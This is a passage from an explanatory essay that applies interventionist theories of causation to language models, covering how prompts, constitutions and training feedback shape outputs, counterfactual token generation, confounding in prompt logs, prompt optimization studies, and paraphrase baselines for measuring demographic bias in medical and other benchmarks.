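# Whether prompts, written principles and training feedback causally control what a language model writes

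## Language models and the interventionist idea of a cause

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People steer what the models write by putting instructions in the input, by drawing up written principles for use in training (a "constitution"), and by judging outputs so that training can change later ones. People ordinarily talk about this steering as causation, as when they say an answer came out in French because somebody asked for French. Interventionism, a family of theories from philosophy and statistics, defines this "because" precisely: X causes Y if setting X from outside would change Y. Whether instructions, principles and feedback meet this standard is a separate question from why they so often fail to bring about what people wanted. Those failures could stem from the causal relation itself or merely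 from how companies train their models.

### From prompt to text

A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt is all the text a model has before it begins to write, including the user's question, the conversation so far, and any standing instructions from the developer. The model uses the prompt to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns these scores into the probability that each token comes next. The model computes the scores through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterward, so the same prompt yields the same probabilities each time, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware.

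To turn the probabilities into text, the program draws one token at random in proportion to them, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole computation again on the longer text. This process is called sampling, and a 300-token answer takes 300 rounds. Early draws affect later ones a good deal. For example, once the first word happens to be "Voici", French words hold most of the probability for the second.

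Temperature is a number T, chosen by the developer, that controls how random the draw is. The program divides every score by T before turning the scores into probabilities, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Take three candidate tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 the first rises to 0.87, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.51. As T approaches zero, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1. A low temperature makes the draw less random but doesn't change the scores, so if the wrong token has the highest score, the program will pick it almost every time.

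An instruction is the part of a prompt that specifies what the output should be like, such as "answer in French" or "use at most a hundred words". The model receives it as tokens, like the rest of the prompt. An instruction acts while the model is writing and does not change the weights, and its influence ends when the text containing it is no longer in the input.

A constitution is a written set of principles, such as being honest or refusing to help with weapons, that developers use in training to produce or judge a model's answers. A person or another model can apply the principles to particular answers. This happens long before a user types anything, and the constitution need not appear in the prompt. If it doesn't, it can affect an answer only through the weights it helped to shape.

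Training feedback consists of judgements of a model's outputs, made by people or programs, which developers use to change the model's weights. For example, a judge marks one of two answers as better, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar answers more probable. Feedback therefore also acts before the user arrives. It changes the model's computation, and with it the response to every later prompt, whereas an instruction changes only the input.

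### Observing and setting

When atmospheric pressure drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and shortly afterwards a storm comes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* uses this example to show how a perfectly regular sequence can still be spurious. A low reading is a good reason to expect a storm, but lowering the reading by hand would not bring one on. The pressure is a confounder, a common cause that makes the reading and the storm vary together without either causing the other.

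In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), the philosopher James Woodward proposes a way to test whether a barometer's reading causes the weather without knowing about atmospheric pressure. A random number generator chooses a high or low reading, and the experimenter moves the dial there and nails it in place. After enough repetitions, the reading no longer correlates with the weather, because the procedure has broken the link between the pressure and the dial that the correlation depended on.

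Observing a variable and setting it can lead to very different probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example with the same structure. Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. The deficiency causes her to eat bananas and to get migraines, each with probability 0.9. On other days, each has probability 0.1. Bananas do not affect her migraines. If she observes that she has eaten a banana, the probability of a deficiency rises from 0.2 to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and the probability of a migraine is about 0.65. Updating a probability on an observation in this way is called conditioning. If something outside the usual pattern makes her eat the banana, eating it is not evidence of a deficiency. The probability of a deficiency stays at 0.2, and the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The probability of a migraine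 is also 0.26 if something stops her from eating a banana.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x, so that the two results are P(migraine | banana) ≈ 0.65 and P(migraine | do(banana)) = 0.26. To calculate with the second kind of expression one needs a causal model: a set of variables, with a rule for each that gives its dependence on its direct causes. (Some variables get their values from outside the model and need no rule.) The same encyclopedia entry illustrates this with a gas grill:

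- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. An intervention on the flame replaces its rule with "Flame = 1", as if someone had lit a small kerosene fire in the grill. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level is still 3, because intervening on the flame changes only its effects, not its causes.

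A chatbot fits the same format, if one is willing to lump a great deal together:

- Prompt = whatever the user and the developer decide to put in
- Weights = the result of training, including feedback and any constitution
- Probabilities = a function of Prompt, Weights and Temperature
- Output = a random draw from Probabilities

The operation do(Prompt = p) replaces the first rule and leaves the other three standing. Training feedback belongs to the second.

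### What counts as an intervention

Unlike crossing out a rule on paper, a real manipulation might disturb several things at once. Woodward, partly with his colleague Hitchcock, has tried to state the conditions a process must meet to show that X causes Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists his four conditions. Let X be whether the prompt contains the sentence "answer in French", Y be the language of the answer, and the candidate intervention be a user's decision to add the sentence.

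The first condition is that the intervention alone determines X. Normally it does, since the sentence is present exactly when the user typed it. The condition fails if the app also inserts such a sentence whenever a phone has French settings.

The second condition is that the intervention must not affect Y except through X. The placebo effect can break this condition in a drug trial, because getting a pill makes patients hopeful and the hope, rather than the drug, helps them recover. Our user breaks it if her decision to have a French answer also leads her to translate her question into French, since the French question alone might have been enough to get a French answer.

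Third, no cause of the intervention may affect Y by another route. Suppose the user grew up in Lyon. She is then more likely both to add a sentence asking for French and to write the rest of the prompt in French. Her native language would be a common cause, like the atmospheric pressure in the barometer example, and the added sentence might have no effect on Y.

The last condition is that all other causes of Y keep their values, except those on the path from the intervention through X to Y. The rest of the prompt, the weights and the temperature must stay the same. If the provider swaps in a new model between the run without the sentence and the run with it, any difference in the output could be due to the new model. The network's internal calculations may change, because the sentence affects the output through them.

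An experimenter can meet all four conditions by sending one fixed question many times to one fixed model and tossing a coin each time to decide whether to include the sentence. Ordinary use often breaks the third condition, so a log of conversations in which requests for French precede French answers is weaker evidence than it looks. The fact that users act freely doesn't solve this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point against older theories that defined causes as means by which a free agent could bring something about. In its example, an experimenter might look at the atmospheric pressure and freely choose to set the dial to match. An intervention also doesn't need a person, and a script that inserts the sentence at random works as well as a human, usually better.

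Pearl and Woodward define interventions differently. For Pearl, an intervention replaces one rule in a model and leaves every other rule in force, and he does not ask whether anything in the world could carry out the replacement. For Woodward, an intervention is a causal process defined relative to a particular effect Y, and it must make sense to suppose that the process occurs. His version also avoids a circle. Pearl's "every other rule" seems to include the rule that connects X to Y, which is awkward if the purpose is to explain what it is for X to cause Y. Woodward's four conditions mention other causal relations but never that one. Both versions still use causal words, so neither reduces causation to something non-causal, and neither is meant to. Whether an intervention is possible is seldom a problem for prompts, since anyone can type one, but it may be for more abstract candidates,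 such as "the instruction" considered apart from any wording.

They also measure effects differently. Pearl's causal effect is the whole distribution P(Y | do(X = x)), which also depends on all the other causes of Y. The measure that goes with Woodward's conditions is the difference between two settings of X in a stated background. In an invented example, the probability of a French answer to an English question is 0.97 with the sentence in the prompt and 0.01 without it. For a French question, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.96. With the sentence present, Pearl's quantity is nearly the same in both backgrounds. The difference, which shows what the sentence contributes, is 0.96 for the English question and 0.03 for the French one.

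Interventionism's rivals include causal process theories, defended by the philosopher Wesley Salmon and others, which require a continuous physical process that transfers energy or something like it from cause to effect. These theories imply that a gardener's failure to water a plant cannot cause its death. Interventionists hold that it can, because watering would have made a difference, and that a developer's failure to include an instruction can cause a bad answer in the same way.

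### Causes that do not guarantee their effects

Smoking causes lung cancer, although many smokers never get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on probabilistic causation gives two reasons why a cause may lack a regular effect. Circumstances vary (some smokers have a genetic susceptibility, others don't), and some processes may be matters of chance even when all the circumstances are fixed. Interventionists can accept both reasons. Woodward's definition of a direct cause, as quoted in Baumgartner's *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, requires a possible intervention on X that will change "Y or the probability distribution of Y" while everything else in the model stays fixed. According to Baumgartner, the "or" is there so that the theory covers probabilistic systems as well as deterministic ones.

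A language model has both sources of irregularity, chance and circumstances, and they can be separated. The random draw can produce an English answer even when French had a probability of 0.97. The draw is usually pseudorandom, meaning that a fixed procedure generates the numbers and anyone who knew them could predict the token. With the temperature near zero, the draw stops affecting the answer. If the instruction still works on some questions and fails on others, the reason must be the circumstances, mostly the rest of the prompt.

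An instruction could also have an influence that no overall comparison would reveal. Woodward's *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective* discusses birth control pills, which raise the risk of thrombosis directly but also lower it by preventing pregnancy, itself a cause of thrombosis. Pregnancy is a mediator here, a variable through which a cause has its effect. If the two influences canceled exactly, taking the pill would not change the total risk, but it would still be a direct cause of thrombosis, as one could show by holding pregnancy fixed. Something similar might happen with the instruction "do not mention elephants". It forbids the word, which should make it rarer, but also puts the word into the prompt, which might make it more common.

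### Two questions

Woodward's criterion for being a cause is easy to meet. X has a total effect on Y if some intervention on X alone would change Y for some values of the other variables. An instruction that made a difference in only one odd conversation would therefore qualify. He adds that people who want control also need to know which settings of the cause change the effect, in what way, and under which background circumstances. Showing that a causal relation exists therefore does not explain why it is undependable.

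The argument that prompts cause what a model writes is that people can set a prompt from outside, with weights and temperature fixed, and the output probabilities then change. An interventionist requires nothing more of a cause. One objection is that "the instruction" is not a single well-defined cause, because it covers many wordings with different effects. Another is that the prompt serves as evidence about what sort of text the network is continuing, so prompting is more like showing somebody a barometer reading than like setting a variable.

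Some attribute the unreliability of instructions to the kind of causal relation between instruction and output, which they say has little stability (it breaks down when background conditions change) and little specificity (fine differences in the instruction do not correspond to fine differences in the output). The competing explanation is that the relation could be reliable enough, but faults in current training methods make it unreliable.

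## The case that setting a prompt is an intervention

A language model with fixed weights leaves no room for a confounder like the atmospheric pressure in the barometer example. A user's mood, native language and reasons for asking all influence what she types, but once the program has the full prompt, nothing else about her can reach the answer. An output should therefore have the same probability whether someone finds the prompt in a record or puts it there on purpose:

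P(output | do(prompt)) = P(output | prompt)

If this is right, anyone who can run a model can measure the causal effect of a prompt just by running it.

### Why observing and setting coincide

Let X be the whole prompt and Y the output, with constant weights and temperature. The habits of the people typing give the prompts some distribution P(X). The probability of finding a particular prompt together with a particular output is

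P(X = x, Y = y) = P(X = x) × P(Y = y | X = x)

Conditioning on X = x divides the joint probability P(X = x) P(Y = y | X = x) by P(X = x), which leaves P(Y = y | X = x). The intervention do(X = x) replaces the first factor with 1, because people's habits no longer determine the prompt. It leaves the second factor unchanged, so the result is again P(Y = y | X = x).

Any two variables can be factored this way, including Cheryl's bananas and migraines, so the algebra alone doesn't establish causation. The step works for prompts because the second factor is a rule of the causal model that describes how X produces Y. P(migraine | banana) isn't such a rule, because it depends on what the banana indicates about her potassium.

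In a long conversation, the model's earlier answers influence later prompts because the user reads them and reacts. This doesn't undermine the case that setting a prompt is an intervention, since the later prompt includes those answers and the program makes fresh random draws for each new token.

Not everyone draws the graph this way. *Causal Prompting* (2024) adds an unobserved variable U, described as a latent concept or the result of implicit reasoning, with one arrow to the prompt and another to the answer. That would make U a confounder. For a fixed model it is hard to see what the second arrow could stand for. The training text did shape the weights, but a constant can't make two other things vary together, and any reasoning inside the network starts after the prompt has arrived. (Whether the model should itself treat its prompt as observed or as set, which *A Tale of Two Structures*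 (2025) asks, is a separate matter.)

### Prompting as experiment

In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026), Sander Beckers of University College London takes it to be literally true that giving a language model an input causes it to produce an output. His causal model contains the prompt, the tokens and the finished output. The prompt is the only root variable, meaning that nothing else in the causal model causes it. He counts the temperature, the sampling process and any adjustments after training as part of the language model, so changing the temperature effectively gives a different language model.

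In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, a position paper for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, Holtzman and Tan treat both prompting and mechanistic interpretability as causal intervention. Prompting changes the model's input, while mechanistic interpretability tries to explain the model's behavior by examining and altering its internal parts. One of their examples is shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Models do far better with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, than with other shifts. An experimenter can discover this by changing one number in the prompt, and the result is evidence about where the ability came from.

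Holtzman and Tan also answer the complaint that prompts are brittle, meaning that trivial edits can change the output drastically. They think this sensitivity is useful to a scientist because it shows which factors matter. This seems right as a point about causation, since an edit that drastically changes the output is a cause of that change. But the sensitivity is less helpful to someone who wants to control the output.

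Holtzman and Tan's answer to "prompt hacking" is weaker. Critics worry that researchers try prompts until one gives a good test score, much as some scientists try statistical analyses until one gives a significant result. Holtzman and Tan reply that a model can only be evaluated together with a prompt and a sampling method, so a better prompt shows a real capability of the combination. This answers the objection that prompts get in the way of measuring "the model itself", but it doesn't rule out luck. The best of two hundred prompts probably scores well partly because it happens to suit the particular test questions, and researchers would have to test it on new questions to find out how much.

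Setting a prompt also doesn't necessarily set what the prompt is about. *Mathematical Reasoning via Intervention-Based Time-Series Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a procedure that adds a sentence to a math problem telling the model to assume mastery of some concept, collects many answers and checks them. The procedure chooses the concept, so the difficulty of the problem doesn't influence the choice. The paper compares this to a drug trial, where giving the drug is an intervention whatever the drug then does in the body. It acknowledges that the sentence may also directly activate a second concept, which would mix two effects in the estimate. Even then, the procedure intervenes cleanly on the prompt, but not on mastery of the concept.

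### What this answer would have been

So far the question has been how probable an output is under a given prompt, but people also ask about single cases. For example, if a user asks a model for its favorite color and it answers "Blue", what would it have answered on that occasion if the user had asked for its favorite food?

If the temperature is zero, the obvious method is to ask the second question and see. Beckers argues that this is also correct when the output involves chance. He calls it the simple semantics of counterfactuals, and writes it as

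P\*(Y\* = y\* | Y = y, X = x, X\* = x\*) = P(Y = y\* | X = x\*)

The asterisks mark the hypothetical prompt and output. The left side is the probability that the output would have been y\* under prompt x\*, given that the actual prompt x produced y. y doesn't appear on the right side, so this probability doesn't depend on the actual output.

Beckers's proof depends on how he treats chance. On his account, we can learn from an observation what a chance process did with the inputs it had, but not what it would have done with other inputs. Every token of an output depends on the entire prompt, so changing any part of the prompt would change the inputs to every token choice. The actual output is therefore no evidence of what those choices would have been. Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question (what goes with what, what happens if we act, and what would have happened). On Beckers's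 account, all three have the same numerical answers when the question is about whole prompts, though he stresses that they still differ in meaning.

Two other groups think the actual output does carry information about the random draw that produced it. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, separate the randomness from everything else with a statistical device called the Gumbel-max trick. The program takes the logarithm of each token's probability, adds a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its original probability. All the randomness is now in the added numbers, so one can keep them fixed while changing the text.

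Suppose tokens A and B have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their random numbers are 0.3 and 0.5. Adding each random number to the natural log of its token's probability gives totals of −0.21 for A and −0.42 for B, so the model writes A, which has the higher total. If another prompt changed the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the same random numbers would give −0.06 and −0.70, and the model would still write A. If a prompt changed them to 0.5 and 0.5, the totals would be −0.39 and −0.19, and the model would write B.

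Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator during the original run so that they can reproduce the same random numbers. In their illustration, a model says its favorite color is blue and adds that blue is the color of the sea. If we change "blue" to "purple" and let the model continue with new random numbers, it might thank the user for asking. With the original random numbers, it says that purple is the color of lavender, which has the same form as the first answer. Ravfogel and colleagues work backward from a finished text to the random numbers that could have produced it, so they get a range of possible alternatives. In the two-token example, if we know only that A was chosen when its probability was 0.6, the probability that it would also have been chosen at 0.5 is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, whereas Beckers's answer is 0.5.

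With the Gumbel methods, the outcome switches from the actual token to another only if the other token's probability has risen by a larger factor than the actual token's. This property, called counterfactual stability, makes the alternative resemble the original, sometimes in odd ways. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always raises the probability of the token that was produced. In the favorite-food case, that would favor answers beginning with "Blue", perhaps including blue cheese.

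A deeper difficulty, which Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge, is that experiments can't show which account of the sampler's randomness is correct. Imagine a hundred equally likely states of the sampler. Under prompt A, 30 of them give the answer "yes", and under prompt B, 50 do. If the model has just said "yes" to A, it would certainly have said "yes" to B if the 30 states are all among the 50, and certainly not if none of them are. In both cases, repeated runs give "yes" about 30% of the time under A and 50% under B. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel choice as simple and long used in models of human decision-making, which is a reason to try it but hardly evidence that it is true of a given chatbot.

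The real sampler is pseudorandom, so in principle there is a fact about what it would have produced under the other prompt. Beckers argues that this fact would be useless, because if the program takes its starting number from the clock, the output could depend on the day it ran. He also objects that the Gumbel methods replace the sampler yet treat the result as the same language model, and that they introduce biases that stability doesn't require. In one of his examples, the tokens 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the model produces 1. Under the other prompt, the probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The Gumbel method changes these to 0.35, 0 and 0.65, although nothing in the actual outcome favors 2 over 0.

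The simple semantics also has a strange consequence. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000 with equal probabilities, and adding "please" to the prompt would not change those probabilities. Suppose the model picks 1. Under counterfactual stability, it would certainly have picked 1 with "please" as well. According to Beckers, the chance of that is one in a thousand. Many people will feel that a word that changes no probabilities shouldn't change the number either, though those who think of each run as a fresh roll of the dice may disagree.

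I don't think one has to choose between the methods, because they suit different purposes. Running the model again shows what a prompt tends to do, and it works on commercial models whose sampler is hidden. It also suits the search for explanations, where one looks for a small change to the prompt that greatly changes the answer, and a bias toward similar answers would hinder the search. Keeping the random numbers suits comparisons that chance variation would obscure. Chatzi and colleagues use it to look for bias in how models treat demographic groups. Ravfogel and colleagues use it to check alterations to the network for side effects, and found that changes aimed at gender also altered unrelated text. Beckers himself allows stability as an optional restriction, which one can calculate from the model's probabilities without using the sampler.

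All of this is compatible with the claim that prompts are causes. Both Gumbel methods reproduce the model's probabilities exactly, so they give the same P(output | do(prompt)) as Beckers does. They differ from Beckers only in what they imply would have happened in individual cases.

### Phrases in logs of ordinary use

The equation at the start of this section is about whole prompts, but people usually want to know the effect of one part, such as the instruction "be concise". A part can have a confounder even if the whole prompt can't, because the person who decides whether to type the instruction also decides what to ask.

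In a hypothetical log of 1,000 prompts, half come from experts and half from novices. Experts add "be concise" to 80% of their prompts, and novices add it to 20%. Experts ask harder questions, so the model answers 60% of theirs correctly and 90% of the novices', whether or not the prompt includes the phrase.

| | With "be concise" | Correct | Without it | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 400 | 240 | 100 | 60 |
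| Novices | 100 | 90 | 400 | 360 |
| All | 500 | 330 (66%) | 500 | 420 (84%) |

The phrase has no effect on accuracy. If an experimenter added it to every prompt, accuracy would be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 90% = 75%, and if she removed it from every prompt, accuracy would also be 75%. In the log, accuracy is 18 percentage points lower for prompts with the phrase because 80% of them come from experts, compared with 20% of those without it, and accuracy is 60% on experts' prompts and 90% on the rest.

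Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe the same problem in systems that send each question to one of several models. If the harder questions go to the larger model, that model may look worse than the smaller one. They write the quantity developers want as E[Y(a)], the average result if every question had received treatment a, where a could be a particular model or prompt template.

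With the right records, one can correct the comparison by calculating the accuracy within each group and averaging over the groups in their true proportions, which gives 75% for both columns. Another way is to weight each prompt by one over the probability that someone in that group would make the same choice about whether to include the phrase. Each expert prompt with the phrase counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and each novice prompt with it counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The weighted number of correct answers is 240 × 1.25 + 90 × 5 = 750 out of a weighted total of 1,000, or 75% again.

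Both repairs need a record of who was an expert, or of an adequate substitute such as the question's difficulty. They also need some experts who left the phrase out and some novices who included it. If every expert had used it and no novice had, we couldn't learn anything about the phrase's effect from the log.

The way people score the answers can also bias the estimate. Frauen and colleagues discuss evaluation by a second language model that favors long answers. Such a judge would make "be concise" look harmful even if the phrase were added to prompts at random, and more data would make the estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

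### Estimating the effects of prompts

Researchers began applying these corrections to prompt optimization in 2026. A prompt optimizer is a program that repeatedly rewrites an instruction and keeps the versions that score well. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, worry that an optimizer trained on past results will favor prompts that happened to get easy questions. They use double machine learning to correct for this. In the example above, an analyst would first use the question alone to predict how likely a correct answer is (60% for experts) and how likely the phrase is to be used (80%). The analyst would then subtract both predictions from what actually happened and check whether the leftover accuracy varies with the leftover use of the phrase. In the invented log it doesn't, so the estimated effect is zero.

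Real prompts differ in more than one phrase, so Chen and colleagues turned each prompt and each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and estimated how changes in the prompt's numbers affect the score for different kinds of question. They then tested whether the estimates ranked unseen combinations of prompt and question correctly, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement on math problems was 0.061 for the causal method and 0.044 for an ordinary predictive model, and on data analysis it was 0.151 and 0.135. The causal method did better on all three of their benchmarks, but all these numbers are low.

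The prompts it found were also slightly better. With them, the model solved 90.0% of 300 math problems, two more problems than with the best rival optimizer's prompts (89.3%). The plain human prompt scored 88.3%. The clearest gain was on the hardest data-analysis questions, where the method scored 50% and the best rival 42%, though there were only 30 such questions.

Probably none of this came from removing confounding. Chen and colleagues had 185 math questions and 201 prompts, and their dataset has 37,185 results, which is 185 × 201. They evidently ran every prompt on every question, so no prompt had an easier set than another. Subtracting the difficulty of the questions may still have helped by making the effects of prompts easier to see. Their experiment can't show whether the method would work on a log like the one with experts and novices.

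In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) collected 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from the logs of the optimizer DSPy to see which kinds of edit went with gains or losses in accuracy. An optimizer doesn't make its edits at random, which can confound the comparison. They therefore estimated how likely each edit was, given the previous prompt's length, number of examples, room for improvement and several other factors, and weighted the pairs accordingly. On average, this correction changed an estimate by 1.8 percentage points.

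Gong and Wen found that, on logic tasks, edits that inserted words such as "concisely", "briefly" or "avoid" were associated with a change in accuracy 8.3 points worse than that of other edits. They suggest that instructions like "be concise" may suppress step-by-step reasoning. On math tasks, inserting phrases like "make sure to" or "do not" was associated with a change 10.3 points worse. Both results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The math result comes largely from one benchmark, where the uncorrected difference was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on the other.

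Gong and Wen rightly decline to call any of these numbers causal effects. Optimizers tend to add "make sure to" instructions after a prompt has failed, and the weighting doesn't account for earlier failures. A weak prompt might therefore cause both the added instruction and the poor result. Optimizers also change several things at once, which violates Woodward's condition that other causes of the effect stay fixed. But a researcher with access to the optimizer, unlike someone studying old conversations, could rerun it, inserting one phrase at a time and choosing at random when to do so.

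## The objection that an instruction is not one well-defined cause

A user supplies a string of tokens. But when people say that an answer is short because somebody asked for a short answer, they mean that the string's meaning caused it, and many strings have roughly that meaning, such as "be concise", "keep it brief" and "just a couple of sentences, please". If these strings have different effects, "the effect of asking for a short answer" doesn't refer to a single quantity.

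Even a single wording changes several things at once. Adding "be concise" to a prompt makes the prompt longer, changes how it ends and introduces a fairly formal word, any of which might affect the output regardless of what the phrase means. The edit may then affect the output through something other than the phrase's meaning, which would violate Woodward's second condition for an intervention. Randomly choosing when to add the phrase doesn't help, because its meaning and these other features still change together.

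The objection applies to the inference from "this string made the difference" to "this instruction made the difference". It doesn't apply to the effect of whole prompts, since two exact strings are about as well defined as causes get.

### Total cholesterol

The problem is older than language models. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines discuss the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease. In their example, the total is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which protects against it.

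Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra unit of LDL raises the risk of heart disease by 0.1 percentage points and each extra unit of HDL lowers it by 0.1. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL and a drug that adds 20 units of HDL both raise total cholesterol by 20, but the diet raises the risk by 2 points and the drug lowers it by 2. So do(total = 200) has no definite effect on risk until someone specifies how the total gets to 200. Interventions on LDL or HDL don't have this ambiguity.

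A prompt's exact words more or less determine its meaning, but the same meaning can be worded in many ways, somewhat as different amounts of LDL and HDL can add up to the same total cholesterol. LDL and HDL have opposite effects, though, whereas most ways of asking for a short answer presumably push in the same direction. How much the ambiguity matters therefore depends on how much the effects of the wordings differ.

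### Versions of a treatment

Epidemiologists have a general form of this problem, which Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, apply to prompts. Doctors can often give the same treatment in several versions. The treatment has a uniquely defined effect only if every version would lead to the same outcome, a requirement that epidemiologists call treatment variation irrelevance. For a model with fixed weights, it would mean that any two wordings w and w′ of an instruction satisfy

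P(output | do(w)) = P(output | do(w′))

with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

Requiring every version of an instruction to have exactly the same effect would rule out nearly every instruction, since almost any change to the tokens shifts the probabilities a little. It would probably rule out aspirin as well, because a tablet taken with food doesn't act exactly like one taken without. It is more useful to compare the differences between versions with the effect of having any version at all. Suppose three ways of asking for French produce a French answer with probabilities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, against 0.01 without any of them. The wordings differ by at most 0.04 and each adds at least 0.94, so treating them as one cause introduces little error. But suppose three ways of asking for a concise answer keep it under a hundred words with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, against 0.2 without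 any of them. Then "the effect of asking for a concise answer" could be anything from 0.1 to 0.7.

### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Researchers often test a model for bias by changing one detail in a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and counting how often the answer changes. Yang and colleagues argue that this count means little unless we also know how often an irrelevant rewording would change the answer. They use paraphrases as a baseline, roughly as a drug trial uses a placebo.

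Their simplest experiment uses MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They removed the questions in which gender matters medically, which left 919 questions about diagnosis, and swapped all the gendered terms ("he" became "she", "male" became "female"). A version of DeepSeek-R1 with 8 billion weights changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. They then had GPT-5.2 reword one sentence in each original question while keeping its meaning. The model changed its answer on 14.1%, and chance could easily produce that 0.8-point difference (p = 0.27). A larger version, with 70 billion weights, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase (p = 0.04). Gender does seem to have affected the larger model's answers, but the swap changed 1.4 points more of them than the paraphrase did. A study without paraphrases would have reported an effect of 7.4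 points.

The comparison is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the gender swap. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of reworded tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore gave GPT-5.2 up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase that changed as many tokens as each targeted edit. For a 28-year-old whose arms hurt when she sneezed, the gender swap changed one token, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

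Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, "yes" is still the most probable answer. Yang and colleagues therefore also calculated how far each edit moved the probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With P and Q for the probabilities before and after the edit, and M for the average of the two,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

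where KL(P, M) is the sum of P(k) × log₂(P(k)/M(k)) over the possible answers k. The result is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if P and Q have no answer in common. For the fall from 0.95 to 0.85 it is about 0.02. For each prompt, Yang and colleagues subtracted the paraphrase's divergence from the targeted edit's, and tested whether the average difference was above zero.

Yang and colleagues used these methods to re-examine MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators had concluded that changes of gender and style influence language models more than they influence human experts. For each description, the model answers three yes/no questions: whether the patient can manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needs resources such as lab tests. The four kinds of edit swap the patient's gender, remove it, add uncertain phrases like "I think", or add colorful language such as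 exclamations and "really". With two Llama models and five statistical measures, this came to 120 tests against the paraphrases. To allow for so many tests, Yang and colleagues lowered the usual threshold for p from 0.05 to about 0.004.

Only 5 of the 120 tests were significant, and all 5 measured the effect of colorful language on the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any question. Colorful language changed the smaller model's answer about managing at home 17 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. That figure may be slightly too high, because colorful rewriting typically altered about half the tokens and GPT-5.2 couldn't always produce a paraphrase that altered as many.

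The method is not too strict to detect an effect. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from *Bias in Bios*, a collection of professional biographies, swapped the gender in each, and asked two Qwen models which profession the person had. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, and the chance of getting such a result by luck was negligible. The log-odds here are the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "professor" and the probability of "nurse". If a model had been undecided, a shift of 0.5 would have lowered the probability of "professor" from 0.50 to 0.38. The models were rarely undecided, so the larger one changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase, and a count of changed answers would have suggested almost no bias.

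### What equal rates leave open

The MedQA result shows that a raw count of changed answers is a poor measure of how much a model responds to gender, but gender may still have an effect. The smaller model changed its answer to about 137 questions after the gender swap and about 130 after the paraphrase, and these may not be the same questions. It could have produced these totals even if the swap moved women's diagnoses toward anxiety and men's toward heart disease, while the paraphrase moved answers in no particular direction.

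A similar gap affects one of the paper's other results. In DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios in which a model makes a yes/no decision about a person, changing the person from white to Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average in the larger Llama model. Yang and colleagues report that neither this change nor any of 13 others had a significantly larger effect than a paraphrase. But these tests measured only how far the output moved, not which way. An edit that always pushes toward "yes" and a paraphrase that pushes toward "yes" half the time can move the output equally far on average, and only the edit would then be evidence of bias. The experiment on biographies did test direction, and it found the clearest effect in the paper. (To be fair, Yang and colleagues also tested direction in a set of cases about pain treatment, and found no effect of race in either of the two modern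 models they tried.)

Yang and colleagues interpret their negative results as failures to distinguish an edit from a paraphrase, so the edit may still have had an effect. Rewording a medical case can change its emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable. The paraphrases would then have effects of their own, and a targeted edit would need a larger effect to stand out from them. Modest effects are also easy to miss with 100 patients.

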